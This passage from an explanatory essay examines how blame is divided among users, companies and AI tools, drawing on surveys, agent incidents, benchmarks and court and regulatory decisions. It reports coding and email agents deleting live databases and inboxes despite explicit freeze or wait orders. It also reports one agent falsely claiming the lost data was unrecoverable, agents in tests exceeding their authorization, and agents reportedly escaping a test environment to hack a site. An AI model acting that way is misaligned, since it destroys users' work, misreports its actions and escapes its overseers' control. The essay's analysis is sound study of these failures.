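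Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) reports that 78% of leaders think employees get adequate AI training, but only 56% of entry- and mid-level employees agree. This gap could help explain disputes about skill. If a new analyst sends a client a report with an invented statistic, a manager who believes the company trained the analyst properly will probably blame carelessness, while the analyst may blame a lack of training. The survey didn't ask about such cases, so this is only a plausible consequence of the gap.

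### Blame as a clue to what went wrong

In the *PNAS* opinion article *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that institutions should study complaints about AI even when the complaints blame the wrong thing. They agree with Porter and colleagues that an AI system can't be morally responsible, and they accept that blaming an algorithm can protect the engineers and executives who made the decisions. But they think treating all such blame as scapegoating throws away useful information.

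Killoran and Park divide complaints into three types. In "ignorance", people don't understand how the system works and say things like "the system just did it". Killoran and Park take this as a sign that the system needs to be more transparent. In "diminished control", people say that the system overruled them or that they couldn't change its decision, which suggests that an organisation has given it too much authority. In "condemnation", people say that the system did something it should never do, such as putting lives at risk, which suggests a problem with the standards for its design or use.

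Their main example is a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that predicts patients' need for care and is not an LLM. The families who sued allege that the algorithm wrongly denied care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. A patient who says "the algorithm refused me" may be blaming the wrong party, but the patient's complaint still gives an investigator reason to check how freely the reviewers could disagree with the algorithm.

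The proposal is sensible, but Killoran and Park present no data on how often a type of complaint points to the right cause. The "ignorance" type seems especially unreliable. A clerk who uploads the wrong contract and doesn't notice may also say "the system just did it", and a more transparent model wouldn't help. Researchers could test the idea by checking whether complaints point to the right cause in incidents whose causes investigators have already established.

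Complaints also reveal only the failures that people notice. An institution that relied on complaints would hear too little from beginners, whose failures were mostly invisible in the conversations that Potts and Sudhof analysed. This also weakens the claim that novices blame LLMs for their own mistakes, because people can't blame anything for a failure they haven't noticed.

### Do novices blame the tool for their own mistakes?

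Psychologists have long studied self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame something else for failure. If it applies to LLM use, users will tend to credit themselves when a report turns out well and blame ChatGPT when it doesn't.

*Don't Blame the Computer* (Moon, 2003) reports this pattern in experiments on people who made purchases with the help of much simpler computers. They tended to blame the computer for disappointing results and credit themselves for good ones. The bias was weaker among people who had told the computer personal information. Many people confide in chatbots, so the bias could be weaker with LLMs than with older software, but these experiments are too old to settle that.

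Self-serving bias would also affect experts, so finding it among LLM users wouldn't show that inexperience causes misplaced blame. There appears to be no experiment that isolates the effect of inexperience. None of the studies above compares whom beginners and experienced users blame for the same failure, and none describes the same failure to outside observers while varying the user's skill. Without such evidence, the claim that people blame the technology for novices' lack of skill is an untested hypothesis.

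Researchers could test this by giving beginners and experienced users tasks in which an LLM fails for a known reason. In half the tasks, the instructions would lead people to leave out a necessary fact. In the other half, the request would be complete, but the model would make an error the researchers had planted. The participants, and observers who read the same conversations, would learn that the answer was wrong and then divide the blame among the user, the model and the product's design.

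If the claim is right, beginners are likely to blame the model for many failures that their own requests caused, and to do so more often than experienced users. If Norman's observation about everyday objects applies to LLMs, beginners are likely to blame themselves for many errors that the researchers planted in the model's answers. Both could happen in the same experiment, even to the same person on different tasks. The observers' answers would show whether other people excuse beginners or blame them more. This matters in a workplace because the user's manager often decides what went wrong.

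## Incidents in which companies, users and tools were blamed

Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted something important in four incidents that drew wide press coverage. The users were an investor working without a programmer, an AI safety researcher, the founder of a software company and engineers at Amazon. Because their skills differed so much, it is worth asking what a more experienced user would have done differently in each case.

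### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app by describing what he wanted to an agent made by Replit, a practice called vibe coding. According to SaaStr, after nine days and more than 100 hours of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent told him the data could not be recovered, but he recovered it.

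Fortune (2025) called the project a software engineer's experiment, but SaaStr described it as vibe coding "without a developer". According to a later SaaStr post, Lemkin built more than ten apps without writing a line of traditional code. He knew the software business well but was a novice programmer.

Lemkin blamed the tool, complaining that it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". The Stack, a technology news site, blamed Lemkin for not reading the manual. Replit's quick-start guide had instructions for restoring an app and its database to an earlier state. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, sided with the customer and called the deletion "unacceptable".

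A more experienced user would probably have recovered the data sooner. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's claim that the data was gone, but that otherwise "the same things would have happened".

He may deserve more blame for the deletion than he accepts. Professional developers normally keep the version of an app they are working on away from customers' data, and would probably have asked whether the agent could access the live database. SaaStr itself asks "Our fault?" and answers that nobody there had imagined the working and live versions would share a database. But Replit gave each app only one database at the time, and vibe coding attracts people who don't know that they should ask about this.

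Separate databases would have protected the live data whatever Lemkin typed. Masad announced automatic separation within days. According to Replit's current documentation, changes made during development no longer directly modify live data. Lemkin kept using the product, and people have since used his apps more than 750,000 times. Both he and the tool had improved by then, so his later success doesn't show which of them was the problem.

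### Summer Yue, February 2026

Summer Yue is the director of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, at Meta's superintelligence lab. She connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts through a person's own accounts. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

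When someone on X asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent or had made a rookie mistake, she replied, "Rookie mistake tbh." She had become overconfident because the same workflow had worked on a "toy inbox" for weeks (IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

A likely explanation, according to TechCrunch, is that the agent lost Yue's order to wait during compaction, when its software replaces the earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. This happens when the conversation grows too long for the model to process at once. Yue's real inbox was much bigger than the test one, so if compaction was the cause, more testing on the small inbox would not have exposed the problem.

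Yue's expertise didn't protect her, even though she told the agent to wait for approval and tried it on unimportant emails first, precautions that many beginners would skip. The trial made her too confident, much as a few minutes' practice with a chatbot misled people in the study by Yu and colleagues into thinking it saved time. Her profession may also be less relevant than it sounds, since someone can know a lot about training models and little about how OpenClaw shortens a conversation. A specialist in running agents might have foreseen the failure.

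Yue's verdict on herself seems harsh. The product apparently discarded a safety instruction without notifying her, and it gave her no working way to stop it remotely. Some people on X suggested better wording for her instruction, while others replied that no prompt is a reliable safeguard. Letting the agent read emails but not delete them would have protected her inbox even if the instruction was lost. But the first sentence on OpenClaw's website advertises that the agent "clears your inbox" (Fortune, 2026), which it can't do without permission to change the inbox.

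### PocketOS, April 2026

Car-rental firms manage their bookings with PocketOS, software made by a small company. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a widely used coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was not a beginner. He had written safety rules for the project and was paying for what he considered the best model available.

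Crane describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do that, it searched for an access token, which works like a password, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the holder to delete data. With one command, the agent deleted the volume, which held both live data and backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

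The next morning, customers arrived at rental desks to collect cars, but the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails.

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising "destructive guardrails" that didn't work, and Railway for accepting the command, issuing such a powerful token and keeping backups beside the data. He put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility.

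Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the older route that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. Abdelwahab disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token has full permissions, because customers could choose narrower ones, but admits that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Railway also recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware reproduces the post in which a relieved Crane announced this and said he had always loved the service.

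Crane could have prevented most of the damage by keeping a recent copy of the data with another company. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane, like Lemkin, learned what the manual said only afterward. The 48-hour delay, which Railway already had on its website, would have made the deletion a minor nuisance for him and any other customer who made the same mistake. If blame depends on who could most easily have prevented the harm, Railway bears more of it than Crane does.

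Crane's title refers to the agent's answer when he asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. Its answer isn't good evidence of why it deleted the volume, because an LLM generates such an explanation from the conversation so far, like any other answer. Yue's agent wrote that it remembered her order and had violated it, but if compaction had removed the order, the agent could have inferred it from her question. Replit's agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, which was much easier to check than its reasons for deleting the data.

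### Amazon, December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, makes a coding agent called Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let Kiro make some changes in mid-December, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". A system that customers used was down for 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's sources were four people familiar with the matter.

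Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one region, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. The engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence.

The two sides also disagree about a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that both outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". On its website, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It also told reporters that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", a narrower denial that does not rule out a failure elsewhere.

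Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems (the ones customers use) and gave staff extra training. According to The Decoder, these measures fit badly with a diagnosis of user error. But a second person's check is a normal protection against human mistakes and would also catch a drastic plan from an agent, so the measures don't show whether the user or the agent was at fault.

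The remedy, a company-wide rule on peer review, does show that Amazon was able to prevent the outage, since an individual engineer can't introduce such a rule. The Financial Times reported that such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but that the engineers in both incidents didn't need it, and that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as their operators. If that is right, "user error" is a poor name for a gap Amazon had left in its own procedures.

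The phrase also doesn't identify the user, who could be the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever set up the engineer's permissions. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. So either someone had changed that setting or someone had approved the action, and Amazon's statement doesn't specify which. An engineer who read and approved a request to delete the environment would deserve much of the blame, while one who had more access than expected, and whose team let the agent work without asking, would deserve less.

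Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool, but an agent can choose on its own to delete the environment, while an engineer working by hand would have to think of it first. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. This would be more convincing if it had compared similar changes made with and without them, and Amazon also has a commercial interest in defending its product.

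The same argument resumed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site. Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, quotes an internal briefing note that listed, among the contributing factors, new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

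Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". But Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed user error, which its own systems had allowed to do more damage than it should have. User error covers only the engineer's decision to trust the advice. In the causal sense that Porter and colleagues set out, the agent's bad advice and the outdated wiki page were also causes.

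The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this to Fortune (2026). Such a rule would make sense if less experienced engineers were worse at spotting an agent's mistakes, but the reports on the outages don't give the seniority of the engineers involved.

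### What incident databases record

These four cases became famous partly because they were dramatic. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. An agent that deletes a database attracts more attention than one that puts last year's prices in a quotation, so these cases can't show whether agents fail more often for beginners.

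Most of the accounts also come from people with something to gain or lose. Crane had angry customers and had contacted lawyers, while Railway needed to reassure its own customers. The Financial Times relied on unnamed employees. The Stack noted that Lemkin didn't publish his full prompts. TechCrunch couldn't independently verify what happened to Yue's inbox, though Krebs on Security (2026) mentions screenshots of her ordering the agent to stop.

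Public databases collect such incidents, but they inherit these problems from the press reports they use. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) calls Yue's case a malfunction, although she called it her own mistake. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Each entry has to explain why the event counts as an AI incident, so it emphasises what the AI did. Counting these entries would therefore overstate how often AI was at fault.

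The AI Incident Database, a separate project, lists the parties harmed and the systems involved. Its *Summer Yue* page lists her as harmed, and its *Railway API* page lists that system as "implicated" in the PocketOS deletion, though "implicated" is not a finding about cause. The database has also applied a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository that records whether the main cause was an AI system, a human or something else. This scheme comes closest to classifying incidents by whether the user or the system caused them. But its "human" category covers users, designers and managers, so Amazon's outage would go in the same category whether the engineer approved a reckless change or the company set the wrong permissions.

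### How often agents exceed their authority in tests

A controlled test can measure how often agents exceed their authorisation, which individual cases can't show. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, used 44 documented cases of agents doing more than their users authorised to create 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare. Each task has a user instruction, a definition of what counts as finishing the job, and one or more actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that posts the user's code on the forum has overstepped, even if it finds the right fix.

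The researchers ran every task on four models from 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3. They tried each model with two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of agent software. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Another LLM judged the runs. A human checked 100 of them and agreed with the LLM on 97 about whether the agent had overstepped.

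| Condition | Overstepped | Compared with | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% | Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| Ordinary pressure, such as a vague request | 23.5% | Malicious text planted in the task | 17.6% |
| Unauthorised action does no direct harm | 20.8% | Unauthorised action does direct harm | 17.9% |
| Agent asked the user before finishing | 14.0% | Agent didn't ask | 21.6% |

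Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. Even when agents completed the task, they overstepped in 19.1% of runs.

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. This applies only to tasks like theirs, which they built around situations known to cause trouble. They also left the unauthorised action technically possible every time, whereas a well-run company would block some of these actions. But the figure could also be too low, because they counted only the actions on their list, which will have missed other kinds of overstepping, and no run was meant to last more than five minutes. The figure is useful for comparing systems, but it is a poor estimate of the risk in an ordinary office.

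*SNARE* (2026), a test of coding agents on harmless requests, reported almost the same number, 19.51%. The match is probably a coincidence, because the test also searched for scenarios that would make agents overstep.

The study by Zhang and colleagues is most useful for judging explanations that blame the user's skill. Every system received the same instructions, so differences in skill can't explain why some systems overstepped much more than others. With the same agent software and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 10.5% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 26.6%. The agent software also made a difference, with GPT-5.6 Sol overstepping in 13.5% of runs with OpenAI's software and 18.9% with Anthropic's.

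A user's skill could still affect how often a system oversteps. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested pairs of harmless requests that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to do. The coding agent Claude Code overstepped 17.1% of the time without that statement and never with it. This is the best evidence that an experienced user, who knows to state the limits, would have fewer accidents.

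But Lemkin and Yue did state limits, and their agents crossed them. Both had been working with their agents for days or weeks, while the tests used short tasks. Zhang and colleagues list several pressures, including a volume of material so large that the agent loses an early detail about what it may do. This seems to have happened in Yue's inbox. Qu and colleagues are also wary of their own 0% result, because they suspect that an agent given an explicit list of permissions matches its actions to the wording and stops working out for itself where the limits are.

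Agents that asked the user first overstepped less, but asking may not be the reason. The agents chose when to ask, and those that asked may have been more cautious anyway. The "user" was also another LLM, which had exact information about which actions to refuse and could not tire of answering. Real users differ in how well they can answer, and a lack of technical knowledge could matter a great deal. If PocketOS's agent had asked a beginner for permission to delete a volume to fix a credential problem, the beginner might well have said yes.

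## Court and regulator decisions on responsibility

A beginner who lets an agent delete a database is one cause of the loss. A court would also ask who had a duty to prevent the loss, and that could be the beginner's employer or the company that sold the agent.

The person with a legal duty to prevent a harm may not be its main cause. If a lawyer cites a court case that a chatbot made up, the false text came from the chatbot, but the lawyer was supposed to check it. In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the law supports their arguments. The chatbot's maker certifies nothing to the court. A court that rules against the lawyer therefore decides who is responsible for the error, but not how much of it was due to the lawyer's lack of skill and how much to the model.

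### Invented citations in court filings

*Mata v. Avianca* made this problem famous. Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, did the research with ChatGPT. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading the cases it cited, and six of them did not exist.

Schwartz had practised law for more than 30 years but was new to ChatGPT. He testified that he hadn't thought it could make up cases. When he asked whether one of the cases it had given him was real, ChatGPT answered yes, which reinforced his mistake.

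In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He fined Mata's two lawyers and their firm $5,000. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that they also had to write to each judge the brief named as the author of an invented opinion. Much of the penalty was for what they did after the mistake. Avianca's lawyers said in March 2023 that they couldn't find the cited cases, but Mata's lawyers stood by them until late May. Castel indicated that a prompt admission would have made a large difference.

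Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that relied on hallucinated material. It held about 712 decisions around the end of 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that it had 1,600 from 35 countries by June 2026. Vaquill, a legal software company, found 2,184 cases in the database on October 12, 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States.

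The total roughly tripled in under a year, but that doesn't mean LLMs became less accurate. More people may have used them for legal work, opponents and judges may have checked citations more often, and more people may have reported cases to Charlotin, who relies partly on public submissions. Like the AI incident databases, this one can't be used to calculate an error rate.

### Do courts treat lawyers and novices differently?

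People representing themselves account for most of the US cases in the database, according to an October 2025 analysis by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford. Willison (2025) quotes her calling it "a scandal that so many have been betrayed" by free or cheap AI tools when they can't afford a lawyer. Pfefferkorn blames the tools, but the courts hold whoever filed the document responsible.

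The US federal rule on signing court documents applies to both lawyers and people without lawyers, so both have the same basic duty. But the official notes to the rule let judges take a person's circumstances into account, and many do. In one entry in Charlotin's database, a person filed a document in Hawaii in 2024 with two invented cases and two false quotations, and the judge issued a warning and an order.

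Courts rarely fine self-represented people for filings made with AI, but such fines are becoming more common. By early 2026, US courts had fined at least 24 self-represented people, and more than half of those fines had come since December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. That is a small share of the hundreds of US cases, most of which involve self-represented people. The largest penalty was more than $66,000, over 13 times the fine in *Mata*, so being a novice does not guarantee leniency. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that hallucinations are often only one of the reasons for a sanction, and that many of these people are also "vexatious litigants", who repeatedly bring groundless cases. The fines therefore don't show how a court would treat an honest beginner who made one mistake.

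Lawyers have less excuse. In February 2026 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief with invented quotations, and wrote that ignorance of the risks of generative AI was no longer an excuse, if it ever had been. As in *Mata*, the lawyer's lack of candour counted against her. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) notes that the order cited 239 US cases from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. The court had earlier considered requiring all litigants, with or without a lawyer, to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output, but decided that the existing rules were enough.

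Pfefferkorn also examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that most of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms (Stanford CIS, 2025). Large firms can also file faulty citations, even though they have more staff to check them. *Lacey v. State Farm*, included in ADR Services' *AI Orders Mata Lacey Quinteros* (2025), involved K&L Gates, one of the largest US law firms. A lawyer at another firm, Ellis George, used three AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at K&L Gates without telling them where it came from. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

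Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, noticed two of the errors and asked about them. The lawyers sent a corrected brief that still contained others. Wilner wrote that the first brief had nearly persuaded him before he looked up the authorities it cited. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100 but did not penalise any lawyer individually, because he considered the failure collective.

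Two of the three tools in *Lacey* were legal research products, like those that Magesh and colleagues tested, and the third was Google Gemini. The lawyers at K&L Gates knew how to check a case and had the databases to do it. A rule that somebody must open every cited case before filing would have helped them, but more legal knowledge would not have.

### Companies that deploy chatbots

An airline customer has less reason to check a chatbot's answer than someone who has made a promise to a court. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply also linked to a page that ruled out applying after travel, but Moffatt didn't read it. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

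Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Christopher Rivers (2024) interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. Rivers rejected that claim because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there.

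Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure its statements were accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on one of them. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on its website. But according to Business Law Today's summary of the reasoning, customers can't be expected to check one part of a company's website against another. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

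A more experienced user might have followed the link and found the contradiction, so Moffatt's failure to check was one cause of the loss. The tribunal still placed the whole loss on Air Canada. This matches the test of who could have prevented the error with the least effort, because the airline could correct one chatbot more easily than thousands of customers could check its answers.

The decision is well known, but it came from a tribunal instead of a court and does not bind later judges. Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot was probably not an LLM, because Moffatt used it in the month ChatGPT came out. The tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, though, and would apply equally to an LLM on a company's website.

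In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely described Walters as accused of embezzlement. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong, and the journalist soon established that the statement was false and did not publish it. The judge also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless or that Walters had suffered any loss.

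The two decisions are compatible. Moffatt believed what a company wrote about its own fares and lost money, while the journalist doubted a general chatbot's account of a stranger and nobody acted on it. A warning helped OpenAI, but *Walters* doesn't establish that a similar line under the chat window would protect a company that deploys a chatbot, because the judge gave several reasons for the result and the journalist had not been misled.

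### OpenAI's defence in the Raine case

The clearest example of an AI company blaming a user in court comes from a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at age 16. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and offered to help him write a suicide note. Their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Carrier Management, 2025).

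In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI attributed the harm partly to "unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted in PC Gamer, 2025). It also noted that its usage policies, which users agree to follow, prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. In a public statement summarised in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to crisis resources and people he trusted more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts before he used it.

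Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else" and was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* notes that the public can't check either side's account of the chat logs because OpenAI filed them under seal.

Neither side's statements are findings. A company's first response to a lawsuit usually lists every defence it might want later, so OpenAI's response is better evidence of its legal strategy than of what its staff believe caused the death.

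The argument about the terms of use has a weakness, because California treats misuse as a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so unusual that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A company that forbids a use in its terms has evidently thought of it. OpenAI can answer that foreseeing a danger does not prove it was careless, and that it responded by directing users to help. The harder question is then whether those safeguards were good enough for a distressed teenager over a long series of conversations. Raine's skill with chatbots is largely irrelevant to that question.

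Some plaintiffs also want makers held responsible for ordinary bad advice. In 2026 an insurer sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, alleging that ChatGPT convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled, Bloomberg Government reports. In the citation cases, courts hold the person who relied on the chatbot responsible, but the insurer is asking a court to hold the maker responsible as well.

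### State lawsuits over claims that ChatGPT is safe

In June 2026, Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own state courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

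The eight states rely on consumer protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia, and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. They also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so people would trust it, then abused that trust. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect".

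No court has ruled on these allegations. If the states prove them, the users' skill will matter much less than in the Raine case, because a deception claim depends mainly on what the company told the public and whether it was true. The states are in effect accusing OpenAI of overclaiming about safety rather than accuracy, and a user who believed a false assurance is a victim of that deception.

The allegation about trust is similar to what Steyvers and colleagues suggest, that training may make a model's explanations too convincing, but their experiments can't show that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone.

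The states' suits against OpenAI may end without a court finding. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that they follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. A similar settlement with OpenAI could change the product without establishing what harm, if any, ChatGPT caused.

### Andrew Ferguson on "rogue" agents

Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said on September 25, 2026, that companies should stop describing AI agents as though the agents acted for themselves. He was speaking at a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, after several security incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents got out of a badly isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

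WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) reports that Chairman Ferguson said he would resist the idea that agents "break loose" or "have wills and desires of their own". He said records of the agents' actions in many of these incidents show that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said the man who wielded it should face the consequences.

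Ferguson agrees with Porter and colleagues that an AI system can't bear responsibility. The hammer comparison doesn't settle whether responsibility falls on an agent's maker, the company that deploys it or the user, but his earlier decisions give some guidance. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, an AI writing service. As Brinsa (2026) summarises his view in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the maker of a product with lawful uses is liable for a customer's wrongdoing only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the customer would do. On the same day he supported the false-advertising case against DoNotPay. A maker could therefore expect to answer for its own instructions and advertising, but not for every harm a customer causes.

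Ferguson's account of the incidents is also too simple to cover them all. Jer Crane did not tell the agent at PocketOS to delete his company's data, and his written rules forbade destructive actions. Agents in the tests by Zhang and colleagues also sometimes exceeded their instructions. Brinsa points out that the PocketOS agent broke its rules but never exceeded the access it had been given. This supports Ferguson's conclusion better than his hammer analogy does, because somebody chose what the agent could access even when nobody ordered the harmful action.

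Ferguson's statement indicates how the FTC will approach its cases, though, as Brinsa notes, it is not a law or a court ruling. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reports that the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that covers incidents where agents operated outside their test environments. He expects companies to need detailed records of who authorised a task and what the agent was allowed to do. Such records would also help settle disputes like the one over Amazon's Kiro, where it is unclear whether an engineer approved the deletion.

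Other laws may be harder to apply to agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified in the Senate that the main US hacking law applies to people who *intentionally* access a computer without permission. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack, a prosecutor may struggle to find a person with the necessary intent.

### Foreseeable misuse in European Union law

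The EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, directly addresses predictable mistakes by users. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A maker can therefore still be responsible when a user misuses its system. For example, a recruiter who treats a tool's ranking of applicants as final, although the manual calls it advisory, is misusing the tool in a way that its maker could easily predict.

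The Act applies the idea to "high-risk" systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. Their makers must assess the risks of both proper use and foreseeable misuse, reduce them, and describe them in the instructions. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output. A warning in the manual may not be enough to meet this duty. Most uses of a general chatbot are not high-risk, so these duties would not protect someone who asks one about a tax return.

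The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The AI Act sets rules for companies, while the new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect if the claimant has shown that one is likely. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. It covers products that go on sale or into service after that date, and the 1985 rules still apply to older products.

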